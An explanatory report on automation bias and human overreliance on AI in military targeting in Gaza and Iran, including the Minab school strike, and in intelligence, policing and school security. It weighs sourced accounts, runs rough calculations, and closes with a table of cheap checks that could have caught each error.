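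Legal responsibility also works better as a safeguard if the responsible person can refuse a bad system. Hawley, the Army psychologist who worked on Patriot, recalled an early interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for it, so soldiers had to use it "whether they like it or not". Holding their commander responsible would have ensured that somebody answered for an accident, but the soldiers would still have had to use the same interface.

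Operators can also lose out when nothing goes wrong. AIhub points out that when people keep a system reliable by constantly correcting its faults, the system gets the credit. A commander who sees only the good record may then conclude that the unit needs fewer operators.

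## What part did reliance on AI play in strikes in Gaza and Iran?

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran used software to prepare targets far faster than staff could have done by hand. In both wars, people formally approved the strikes. Journalists have reported that some of those people checked too little because they trusted the software, but nearly all of that reporting relies on anonymous soldiers and officials. In the best-documented case, a strike killed more than 150 people at a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, and it is hard to tell whether the people involved were trusting a machine or an old record.

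### From data to a strike

A target begins as data, such as a satellite image, an intercepted call or the location of a phone. Analysts or software interpret the data and record their conclusions, for example that a building is a naval headquarters or that a man commands a rocket unit. Planners use these records to choose targets that suit the campaign. They also check the intelligence, estimate how many civilians a strike might kill and take legal advice. If a commander approves the strike, staff assign an aircraft or missile to it. Afterwards, someone should find out what the weapon hit.

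A "deliberate" target, such as a base, may sit on a list for years before a war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list that the United States has built over decades. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. For a moving target, such as a missile launcher, the military may have to complete every step in minutes.

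Israel's two best-known systems work near the start of this process. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to the journalists who first described it, scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

The American Maven Smart System covers more of the steps. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google designed in the 2010s to help analysts search huge amounts of video. Defense One recounts that Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, and that the software company Palantir took over the work. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on how US forces used Maven in Iran. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield.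 It also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and proposed a line of attack and the munitions.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists generative AI as one of Maven's functions, alongside managing targets and detecting objects in images. Anthropic's language model Claude has been part of Maven. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents, and that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Both accounts could be right if other parts of Maven produced the suggestions. None of these sources connects Claude to the choice of the Minab school.

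### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on an Israeli military AI system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent to be correct, and commanders then approved wide use of the list. The officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Another program alerted them when a target entered his family's home.

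Israel's military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its analysts had to examine every target independently. The two accounts of checking could both be partly true, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name might claim to have obeyed that rule. But the accounts contradict each other about what Lavender does, and outsiders cannot determine which is right while the software and its logs remain secret.

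The 10 per cent error figure must mean that about one in ten of the names Lavender marked was wrong. That would be about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the reported list, though Israel did not attack everyone on it. The figure cannot mean that Lavender wrongly marked 10 per cent of everyone who was not a militant. Gaza had more than two million people before the war, so that would have produced over 200,000 false names, far more than the list contained.

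Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. If officers confirm only that each target is male, they can remove very little error. Suppose one in ten of the wrongly marked people was a woman and the officers caught all of them. The share of wrong names would fall from 10 per cent to about 9. Most of the mistakes would involve men whose contacts or movements resembled a militant's, and the officers would approve all of those.

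If a name is 90 per cent likely to be right and the officer believes that, his trust is calibrated, so relying on the system is not necessarily automation bias. If the account is true, the fault lies in the commanders' decision that one wrong name in ten was good enough to kill on. The commanders may still have come to trust the system too much later. Abraham's sources said that the definition of a Hamas operative sometimes widened, and the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. An error rate from an early sample would then no longer have applied.

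### The thresholds commanders accepted

In December 2024 the Washington Post published its own account of Israel's targeting software. It reported arguments inside the military about the quality of the intelligence and whether staff examined it closely enough, and an internal audit that found some tools misunderstood Arabic slang. But it gave more weight than +972 had to how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. According to the Post, in 2014 they would accept about one in a strike on a senior militant. In the war that began in October 2023, they would accept about 15 for a junior militant and far more for a senior one. Abraham's sources had put the figure for a junior militant at 15 or 20.

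By a rough calculation, the number of bystander deaths permitted per strike matters more than the error rate. If 100 strikes on supposed junior militants each killed the permitted 15 bystanders, and ten of the targets were really civilians, the 90 correct strikes would kill 1,350 civilians. The ten mistaken ones would kill 160, including the men wrongly marked. Perfect identification would therefore prevent 160 of 1,510 civilian deaths, about 11 per cent. Cutting the permitted number from 15 to one would prevent 1,400, even if Lavender made as many mistakes as before.

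These are upper limits, not estimates of how many people died. Israel's military told the Post that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. Still, if the reported thresholds are even roughly right, greater scepticism from reviewers would have saved only a small share of the people at risk. The software mattered because of scale, since a permissive threshold does far more harm when commanders apply it to thousands of names than to a few dozen.

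The Israeli personnel in the replica targeting experiment were wary of AI, but nobody had ordered them to work through a list, so their wariness does not refute the accounts of the officers Abraham interviewed.

### Hundreds of targets a day

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's military, said in 2023 that staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that AI had raised this to 100 a day. Israel's military reported hitting about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the Gaza war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month. Both campaigns averaged roughly 430 targets a day, although the militaries may count targets differently.

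Nobody has shown how much of this pace was due to AI, since large air forces could also bomb quickly without it. But Maven did shorten the preparation. Albergotti reports that planners can do in minutes work that used to take hours or days. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that armed forces deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks operators have far too little time to review each target, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

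The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon has not published. Five teams working nonstop for 24 hours would have about seven minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while twenty teams with 48 hours would have almost an hour. Staff would also have examined many of the first day's targets long before the war, so the reviewers of those targets should in principle have had an easier job than the people who prepared targets in later weeks.

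O'Connor writes that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted. If planners strike the clearest military sites first, the remaining proposals will probably contain a larger share of mistakes, even if the software works as well as before. Reviewers who formed their opinion of the software in the first week would then trust it too much, and speed makes this danger worse. A depleted target list cannot explain the Minab strike, which came on the first day.

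### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school while children were in class. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that at least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next door. The school stood among buildings belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Images taken after the attack showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

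American intelligence had earlier classified the building as a naval facility, but by 2019 it was a school. The many signs of the change included blue and pink paint, as well as new walls and a separate entrance visible in satellite images. The school had run a colourful website for years, and Reuters found it in an Iranian business listing.

The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in corrections. Its automated replacement is years late. GAO pointed out long-standing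 deficiencies in 2020, and in Syria in the 2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The New York Times reported that the imagery in use was also seven years old. That would date it to about the time of the analyst's note, so it may already have shown the new walls. If it did, the failure went beyond a lack of recent pictures, because somebody also had to compare the picture with an older one and ask why the building had changed.

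Staff had at least two more chances to catch the mistake. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, and commanders could order "vetting", an optional check of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone ordered it for this site. In the last review before a strike, staff who see an anomaly can ask for computer-vision software to compare images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

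Counts of the dead vary, and early reports were higher. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 in March, and Defense One gave 175. The prosecutor in Minab put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren, although the breakdown attributed to him in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) adds up to 155. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Airwars gives at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died but did not endorse the figure. The later counts agree closely, so about 157 is the best estimate.

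Washington's statements make responsibility seem more uncertain than it is. Unnamed US officials said in March that the military's own inquiry pointed to an American Tomahawk, and the UN mission independently reached the same conclusion. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said that Iran might have Tomahawk missiles, a claim for which no US official has offered evidence. In May, Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but he did not formally accept blame.

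### Explanations in March

The first explanations came from people who had heard the inquiry's early results. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported on 11 March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied a "target coding" that marked the school as military. According to Gizmodo's summary, officials cited in the article thought AI was unlikely to be the cause and human error was more likely, though investigators did not yet fully understand how the wrong label had been passed on.

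A week later, Albergotti's sources in Semafor, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, went further and blamed the analysts who build target lists from satellite photographs. The article argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in more information than people and because a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

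That argument compares the analysts with an AI check that somebody could have run, so it is little evidence about the software the staff were using, which did not prevent the strike. Much of the article's account of the Minab site is also inferred from normal practice. The article says the compound "would have been" a deliberate target and was "likely" to be on Central Command's old list. Both claims are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than knowing how this target got there.

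In April, Crootof (2026) held the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She compared the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians after a misidentification in 2021. The US military was therefore making fatal targeting mistakes before it relied on Maven as it did in Iran, but the comparison cannot rule out that Maven contributed to the Minab strike.

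### What Bloomberg reported in September

In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that overreliance on AI was one of several causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes the main findings, which came from people involved in the internal review. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and some had expected it to flag outdated data. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

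Bloomberg also described failings unrelated to trust in software. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, which Bloomberg connected to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Their job was to look for civilians, so they might have looked for a school regardless of what the target database contained.

The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both, people had left a false label in a database. Bloomberg's sources add that Maven passed the label on as a recommendation and that some staff then trusted the result. The software could therefore have helped the mistake go uncorrected without having caused it. Palantir's reply is consistent with this, because a company may not be responsible for bad data even if its product makes the data look recently checked. The product can do this by showing an entry from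 an old database in the same display as drone images taken that morning.

The accounts differ on how the site became a target. According to Semafor, it probably came from a list compiled over decades, while Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended it. Maven may have drawn on the old list. In that case, planners working by hand might have chosen the same compound, and nobody can tell whether Maven made the strike more likely without knowing how high it ranked the site. If the site was a low priority, a slower process might not have reached it on the first day.

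Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight than Semafor's. They had taken part in the review, and they spoke after investigators had interviewed service members, whereas Semafor published only a week after news that a formal investigation had begun. But Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, and anyone close to the strike has an interest in who is blamed. The commanders and the software's maker benefit if the blame falls on analysts, as do the officers who approved the target if it falls on Maven.

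People who have commented by name have offered judgements, not new facts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He called targeting a dying career field and said he could hardly find recruits for it as early as 2017. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, and Bloomberg never reported otherwise, but it doesn't show how much that person had examined before deciding.

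Other reports, including The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, say that the military "ignored" warnings. If the warnings include the analyst's 2019 note, the word is misleading, because the targeting staff's system never showed them the note. The failure to connect the two systems was an institutional choice that went back years, and more scepticism about Maven on the night before the war would not have fixed it.

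### The UN mission and the unpublished inquiry

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the United States acted "wilfully", which the mission explained as recklessness. The mission thought that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at and that the failure to identify it as a school went "beyond mere negligence". That is not a finding that anyone knew children were inside. EconoTimes instead describes the crime as making a civilian object the object of an attack, but Shalev and Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) describe it as Anzalone does.

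The finding does not depend on anyone's trust in software, since a commander can be just as reckless in relying on a paper file. The mission was also poorly placed to investigate whether such trust played a part. UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) records its chair telling the UN Human Rights Council that the mission had no access to Iran and that hostilities had further disrupted the flow of information. Shalev writes that the mission sent Washington three letters and received no answer. The mission cited civil society organisations that considered outdated intelligence and poor verification the most likely cause.

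The Pentagon's investigators could answer the question. The military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the Iranian school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been held back, and members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking him to name a publication date by the 26th. Two days later, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November, a report that Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also carried. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released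 the findings.

### What would show automation bias?

Even an inquiry that used the words "overreliance on AI" might not establish automation bias, because staff could have trusted the old label just as much if it had been on paper. Investigators would need to know what the reviewers saw, did and had reason to believe.

| Evidence | Would point to automation bias | Would point to another cause |
|---|---|---|
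| What was on the reviewers' screens | Signs of a school, which they discounted because Maven had proposed the site | Only the old military label |
| How they treated other targets | They checked Maven's proposals less than equally reliable proposals from people | They checked every target equally little |
| How much time they had | Enough to compare images or run a search | Too little for any check, on their commanders' orders |
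| What they knew about Maven | They had learned that it did not test the age of its data, but relied on it anyway | Trainers or commanders had told them that it did |

The most informative detail so far is that staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old data. If Maven had no such function, they overtrusted the system, and anyone who skipped a check because no flag appeared made an omission error. The missing flag would have carried no information, like the missing IFF replies on USS *Gettysburg*. But if staff had good reason to expect a flag, such as a demonstration in which Maven caught old records, an inquiry should direct more of its criticism at whoever gave them that impression.

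An officer who approved the site on Maven's recommendation might also have made a commission error, depending on what contrary evidence was available. The school's website was public, but a reviewer at a classified workstation may not have been able to open it, or had any reason to look it up among 1,000 other targets. Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information and no older photograph for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the label, in which case they passed on a shared error.

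Interviews alone will not settle which version is right. Mosier's pilots remembered confirming evidence that had not been there, and people who approved a strike on a school have much stronger reasons to remember their checks as more thorough than they were. Maven's logs would be better evidence if they show which images and records each reviewer opened, and for how long. Investigators should also count how many outdated targets the same reviewers rejected in the days before the war. If they rejected, say, 50, that would suggest they were checking and Minab was a rare miss, whereas none would suggest they were approving targets routinely.

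### Central Command's changes

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for the inquiry to be published. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg, reports that the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Analysts also receive more open-source information, and Central Command has strengthened its rules for refreshing old targets before a strike.

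The command has responded to a reported case of overreliance on AI by using AI for more checks. This approach has some merit. If the explanation is right, staff expected a check that did not exist, and the command has now added it. Software can repeat a search for a school's website 1,000 times, a task that would bore a person. The public information also gives reviewers a source that does not depend on the military's database.

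The new check will still miss some errors. Suppose that 2 per cent of targets have stale records, and that Maven flags 70 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The chance that an unflagged target has a stale record would then be about 0.6 per cent, down from 2 per cent. But among 1,000 targets, about six stale ones would still go unflagged, and staff may now check unflagged targets less carefully.

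Central Command also needs to find out what its strikes hit. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a human or a machine decided. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies the existing process can repeat such errors faster. He added that militaries seldom get features that prevent civilian harm because they seldom ask developers for them.

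The revised Maven can flag a suspicious entry, but an analyst still has to correct the official database. Until someone does, any other system that draws on the database will receive the old label without the warning.

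## How do machine errors pass through intelligence and police work?

The label on the Minab school had gone out of date. Other errors start as guesses and get stated as facts as people copy them. Suppose an analyst writes that a ship "may" be carrying centrifuge parts, because an entry on its cargo list is ambiguous. A colleague summarises the note for a daily bulletin and leaves out the "may". A planner then writes that intelligence has identified a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Nobody has lied, but only the first analyst has seen the cargo list, and the planner doesn't know that the claim is based on it.

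The US Senate's intelligence committee called this "layering" in 2004, when it examined the false claims about Iraqi weapons that preceded the 2003 invasion. Analysts had built new assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward the uncertainty in them. If a conclusion depends on three inferences, for example, and each is 80 per cent likely to be right provided the earlier ones are, the conclusion has only about a 51 per cent chance of being right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An analyst who takes the first two as settled will put that chance at 80 per cent.

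A language model can make all three inferences in one answer, and its user may see only the last. It can also write up a guess in the style of a finished assessment. In May, an expert told Good Morning America (2026) that AI can almost write the first draft of an intelligence report for an analyst to review. However, such a draft looks as if someone has already reviewed it.

### The Chinese ship

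In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. The public account comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article published on 18 September that relies on four unnamed sources.

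*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises an incident in which an analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Officials looked closely at the underlying intelligence only just before the planned intercept, when they discovered the error and called off the operation.

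The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders received a report formatted like any other and treated it as accurate. If they had read the answer in a chat window, they would have known it came from a chatbot.

Some parts of the story have more support than others. All four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two, including one of the same sources, said that military aircraft were airborne, according to passages of the CNN article reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Only one source said that the report had "almost started a war".

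CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so the answer may have included caveats that the analyst left out. Summaries of the CNN article differ on the analyst's unit. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in Special Operations Command Pacific, while the World Socialist Web Site's *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026) says only that the reporting on the manifest came from that command.

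No official has confirmed or denied the incident. A defence official told Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports. US Central Command did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). In the state-run Global Times, Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) quoted two Chinese analysts but no official. One analyst wanted intelligence staff to keep checking information against several sources, as they traditionally have.

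### Was it automation bias?

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes the incident as an apparent textbook example of automation bias. It may be one, but the published facts don't establish that. If the analyst had a clear description of the cargo and accepted the chatbot's contrary answer, that was a commission error. If the manifest was vague and the chatbot's guess was reasonable, the analyst's main fault was reporting the guess as fact. If the commanders who acted on the report didn't know that an AI had written it, their decision is hard to attribute to overtrust in AI.

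Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention uncertainty or to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see the source of the data.

A 1993 incident that involved no chatbot supports her first point. American officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The dispute angered Beijing but did not lead to fighting, which is one reason to be cautious about the claim that the 2026 report almost started a war. Still, an armed boarding during a war would have been far more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port.

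It would help to know why officials took a closer look. The safeguard worked, though very late, if commanders always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, but the outcome was luck if one official happened to be curious. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that no common standard exists for verifying AI output. The Pentagon has an office to oversee responsible use of AI, but it had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A full staff might not have caught this report, but three people could not have supervised much of what analysts across the military were doing with chatbots that spring.

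### A football match that never happened

A British case is much better documented publicly, because a minister and a parliamentary committee demanded answers. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on advice from West Midlands Police. The police intelligence included as evidence an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

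The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of Parliament that his force did not use AI and that the error came from an internet search. In January 2026 he corrected himself, acknowledging that an officer had got the match from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. For about three months he had not known where a sentence in his force's intelligence came from, even when Parliament asked him. He retired within days of the correction.

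AI probably did not decide the outcome. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, reviewed the advice and found several other inaccuracies, some exaggerating the violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. He concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already wanted. Officers who want a particular answer have little reason to check a convenient detail, whether it comes from a chatbot or a colleague. Anyone on the safety group could have caught the AI error by looking up West Ham's fixtures.

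### From a possible match to an arrest

Face recognition has a longer record of the same problem. A detective submits a picture of a suspect, often a blurred still from a security camera. Software compares it with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photographs and ranks the most similar faces. Many systems return a list whether or not the culprit is in the database, so the top candidate may be the innocent person who looks most like him. An analyst picks one candidate and sends the name to the detective as a lead. The detective typically then shows a witness that person's photograph among five others and, if the witness chooses it, asks a judge for an arrest warrant.

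Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times that June. State police had run a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's video, and according to Williams's lawyers, his expired licence photograph ranked ninth among the candidates. In the document they sent to Detroit, the state police warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. A detective then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not been in the shop during the theft, and she picked Williams.

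Her choice appeared to confirm the software's suggestion, but the two shared an error because both depended on the same poor footage. After a software search, even a real eyewitness adds less evidence than a jury might think. Suppose, with invented figures, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time and an innocent one 10 per cent. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. But if software has searched millions of faces for the one most like the culprit, witnesses might pick even an innocent suspect 40 per cent of the time. A pick would then multiply the odds by only 1.5, because it mostly repeats the software's finding that the two men look alike.

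Some police leaders understood how weak the matches were. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the software used alone would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time, a figure based on impression rather than measurement. He defended the tool on the grounds that his officers never used it alone, but in Williams's case they had added very little to the software's match.

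In the Williams case the detective at least received the document's warning, but in other cases the judge never learned that software was involved. In November 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Quran Reid for six days over thefts of designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. A detective in Jefferson Parish had identified him with face recognition, but the sworn statement for the warrant attributed the identification to "a credible source". A detective in Baton Rouge then used that identification to get a second warrant, for another theft, so both police forces' suspicions came from the same search.

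The Washington Post found in 2024 that police often obscure their use of facial recognition software, for example by writing that they identified someone "through investigative means". In January 2025 it reported that 15 departments had arrested people based on face matches without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said the software had identified a thief "immediately and unquestionably", though similarity scores do not support either phrase.

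### What the investigators did not check

The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches, and found that police could probably have cleared most of the suspects with basic work such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. Detroit police charged Michael Oliver in 2019 with snatching a phone, although tattoos covered his arms and video showed none on the thief's.

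More cases have since come to light. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. A face search had suggested him, and the woman then picked him from a set of photographs. He spent more than two days in custody, although he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away at the time. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025, accused of bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. WDAY News reported in March 2026 that her lawyer had obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the relevant times, records the police could have requested before seeking a warrant.

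In most of these cases officers failed to look for contrary evidence, but the officer who arrested Jason Killinger was shown it. In 2023 software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Killinger to a man the casino had banned, and according to his lawsuit, staff told police that the match was 100 per cent. Killinger produced his driving licence, but the officer decided that it must be false and arrested him. Fingerprints taken at the jail proved Killinger's identity. If the lawsuit is accurate, the officer made as clear a commission error as any in Skitka's laboratory experiments.

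No one can tell from the known cases how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest. Nobody publishes the number of searches or correct arrests, and a wrongly accused person can learn that face recognition was the cause only if someone discloses it. People with a strong alibi and a good lawyer are surely overrepresented in the known cases, and someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail sooner would be missing from them. Most of the people in the known American cases are Black, and in tests published in 2019 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, many algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. A detective who doesn't check alibis therefore puts some people at more risk than others.

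### The cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had eaten a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Omnilert software, which scans the school's camera footage for guns, raised an alert. By Allen's account, about eight police cars arrived some 20 minutes later, and officers with guns drawn made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag and showed him the picture that had triggered the alert.

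The school district's security staff had already reviewed the image, seen no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not know about the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. The officers who drove to the school therefore heard about a possible gun but not about the review.

The superintendent said that the software had done its job by raising an alert for people to examine, and Omnilert said that the process had worked as intended. Both statements are defensible if they refer only to the camera and the reviewers, but a review protects nobody unless its result reaches everyone who received the alert. In the case The Decoder described, the analyst's note about the Minab school also never reached the people who needed it. People have less reason to pass on a cancellation quickly than an alarm, because a cancellation seems to call for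 no action.

A principal would understandably rather report a false alarm than ignore a real one. In January 2025 Omnilert's software had failed to detect the gun of a student who killed a classmate at a Nashville school, because he was poorly positioned for the cameras. But sending armed officers to confront a teenager can itself end in a death, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous here than in most other school emergencies, and a phone call to the security staff would have taken only a minute.

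In Florida that December, an alert from ZeroEyes software put a middle school in Oviedo into lockdown after a student in costume carried a clarinet like a rifle. The company employs people around the clock to review the software's alerts before it notifies a school. Better communication would not have helped in this case, because the reviewers saw the image and passed it on.

### Why screeners miss what is rare

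Reviewers can also miss an error in plain view because they rarely see one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of airport X-rays. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. They missed 16 per cent when one picture in ten had a tool, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

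People who seldom find anything are quicker and readier to answer "nothing there". They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they have adjusted to the odds and that their eyesight has not got worse. The adjustment makes them right more often, but it is still a poor trade-off at an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that many of the misses were hasty key presses. When they let participants take back their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group responded by using harder images that looked more like real luggage. Participants who could correct themselves still missed many rare targets, so haste explains only some of the misses.

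Training does not remove the effect either. Newly trained US airport screeners also missed more weapons when weapons were rare (Wolfe et al., 2013). Most laboratory studies cannot make weapons as rare as they are in real life, because a volunteer would have to inspect thousands of bags to see a handful. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) avoided this problem by using data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game whose players had searched millions of bags. Players found about 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of bags, but only about 27 per cent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent. Real screeners may well do better, since the players were not professionals and their mistakes had no real consequences, but the other studies also found that people miss more items when those items are rare.

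An officer who reviews AI-drafted reports is also looking for rare errors if the drafts are usually right. But reading is different from searching a picture, so these experiments cannot be used to estimate how many false sentences she would miss.

### Who could have checked, and how cheaply?

| Case | A check that would probably have caught the error | Who could have made it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
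| Chinese ship | Compare the claim with the reporting on the manifest | The analyst, or anyone who knew the source | Unknown, perhaps minutes |
| Maccabi v West Ham | Look up the fixture | Any reader | Under a minute |
| Michael Oliver | Compare his arms with the video | The detective | Minutes |
| Angela Lipps | Obtain bank records | The detective, through a legal request | Hours of work, days of waiting |
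| Kenwood High School | Call the security staff | The principal or the school's police officer | A minute |
| Weapon in a bag | Look longer | The screener | Seconds, but for every bag |

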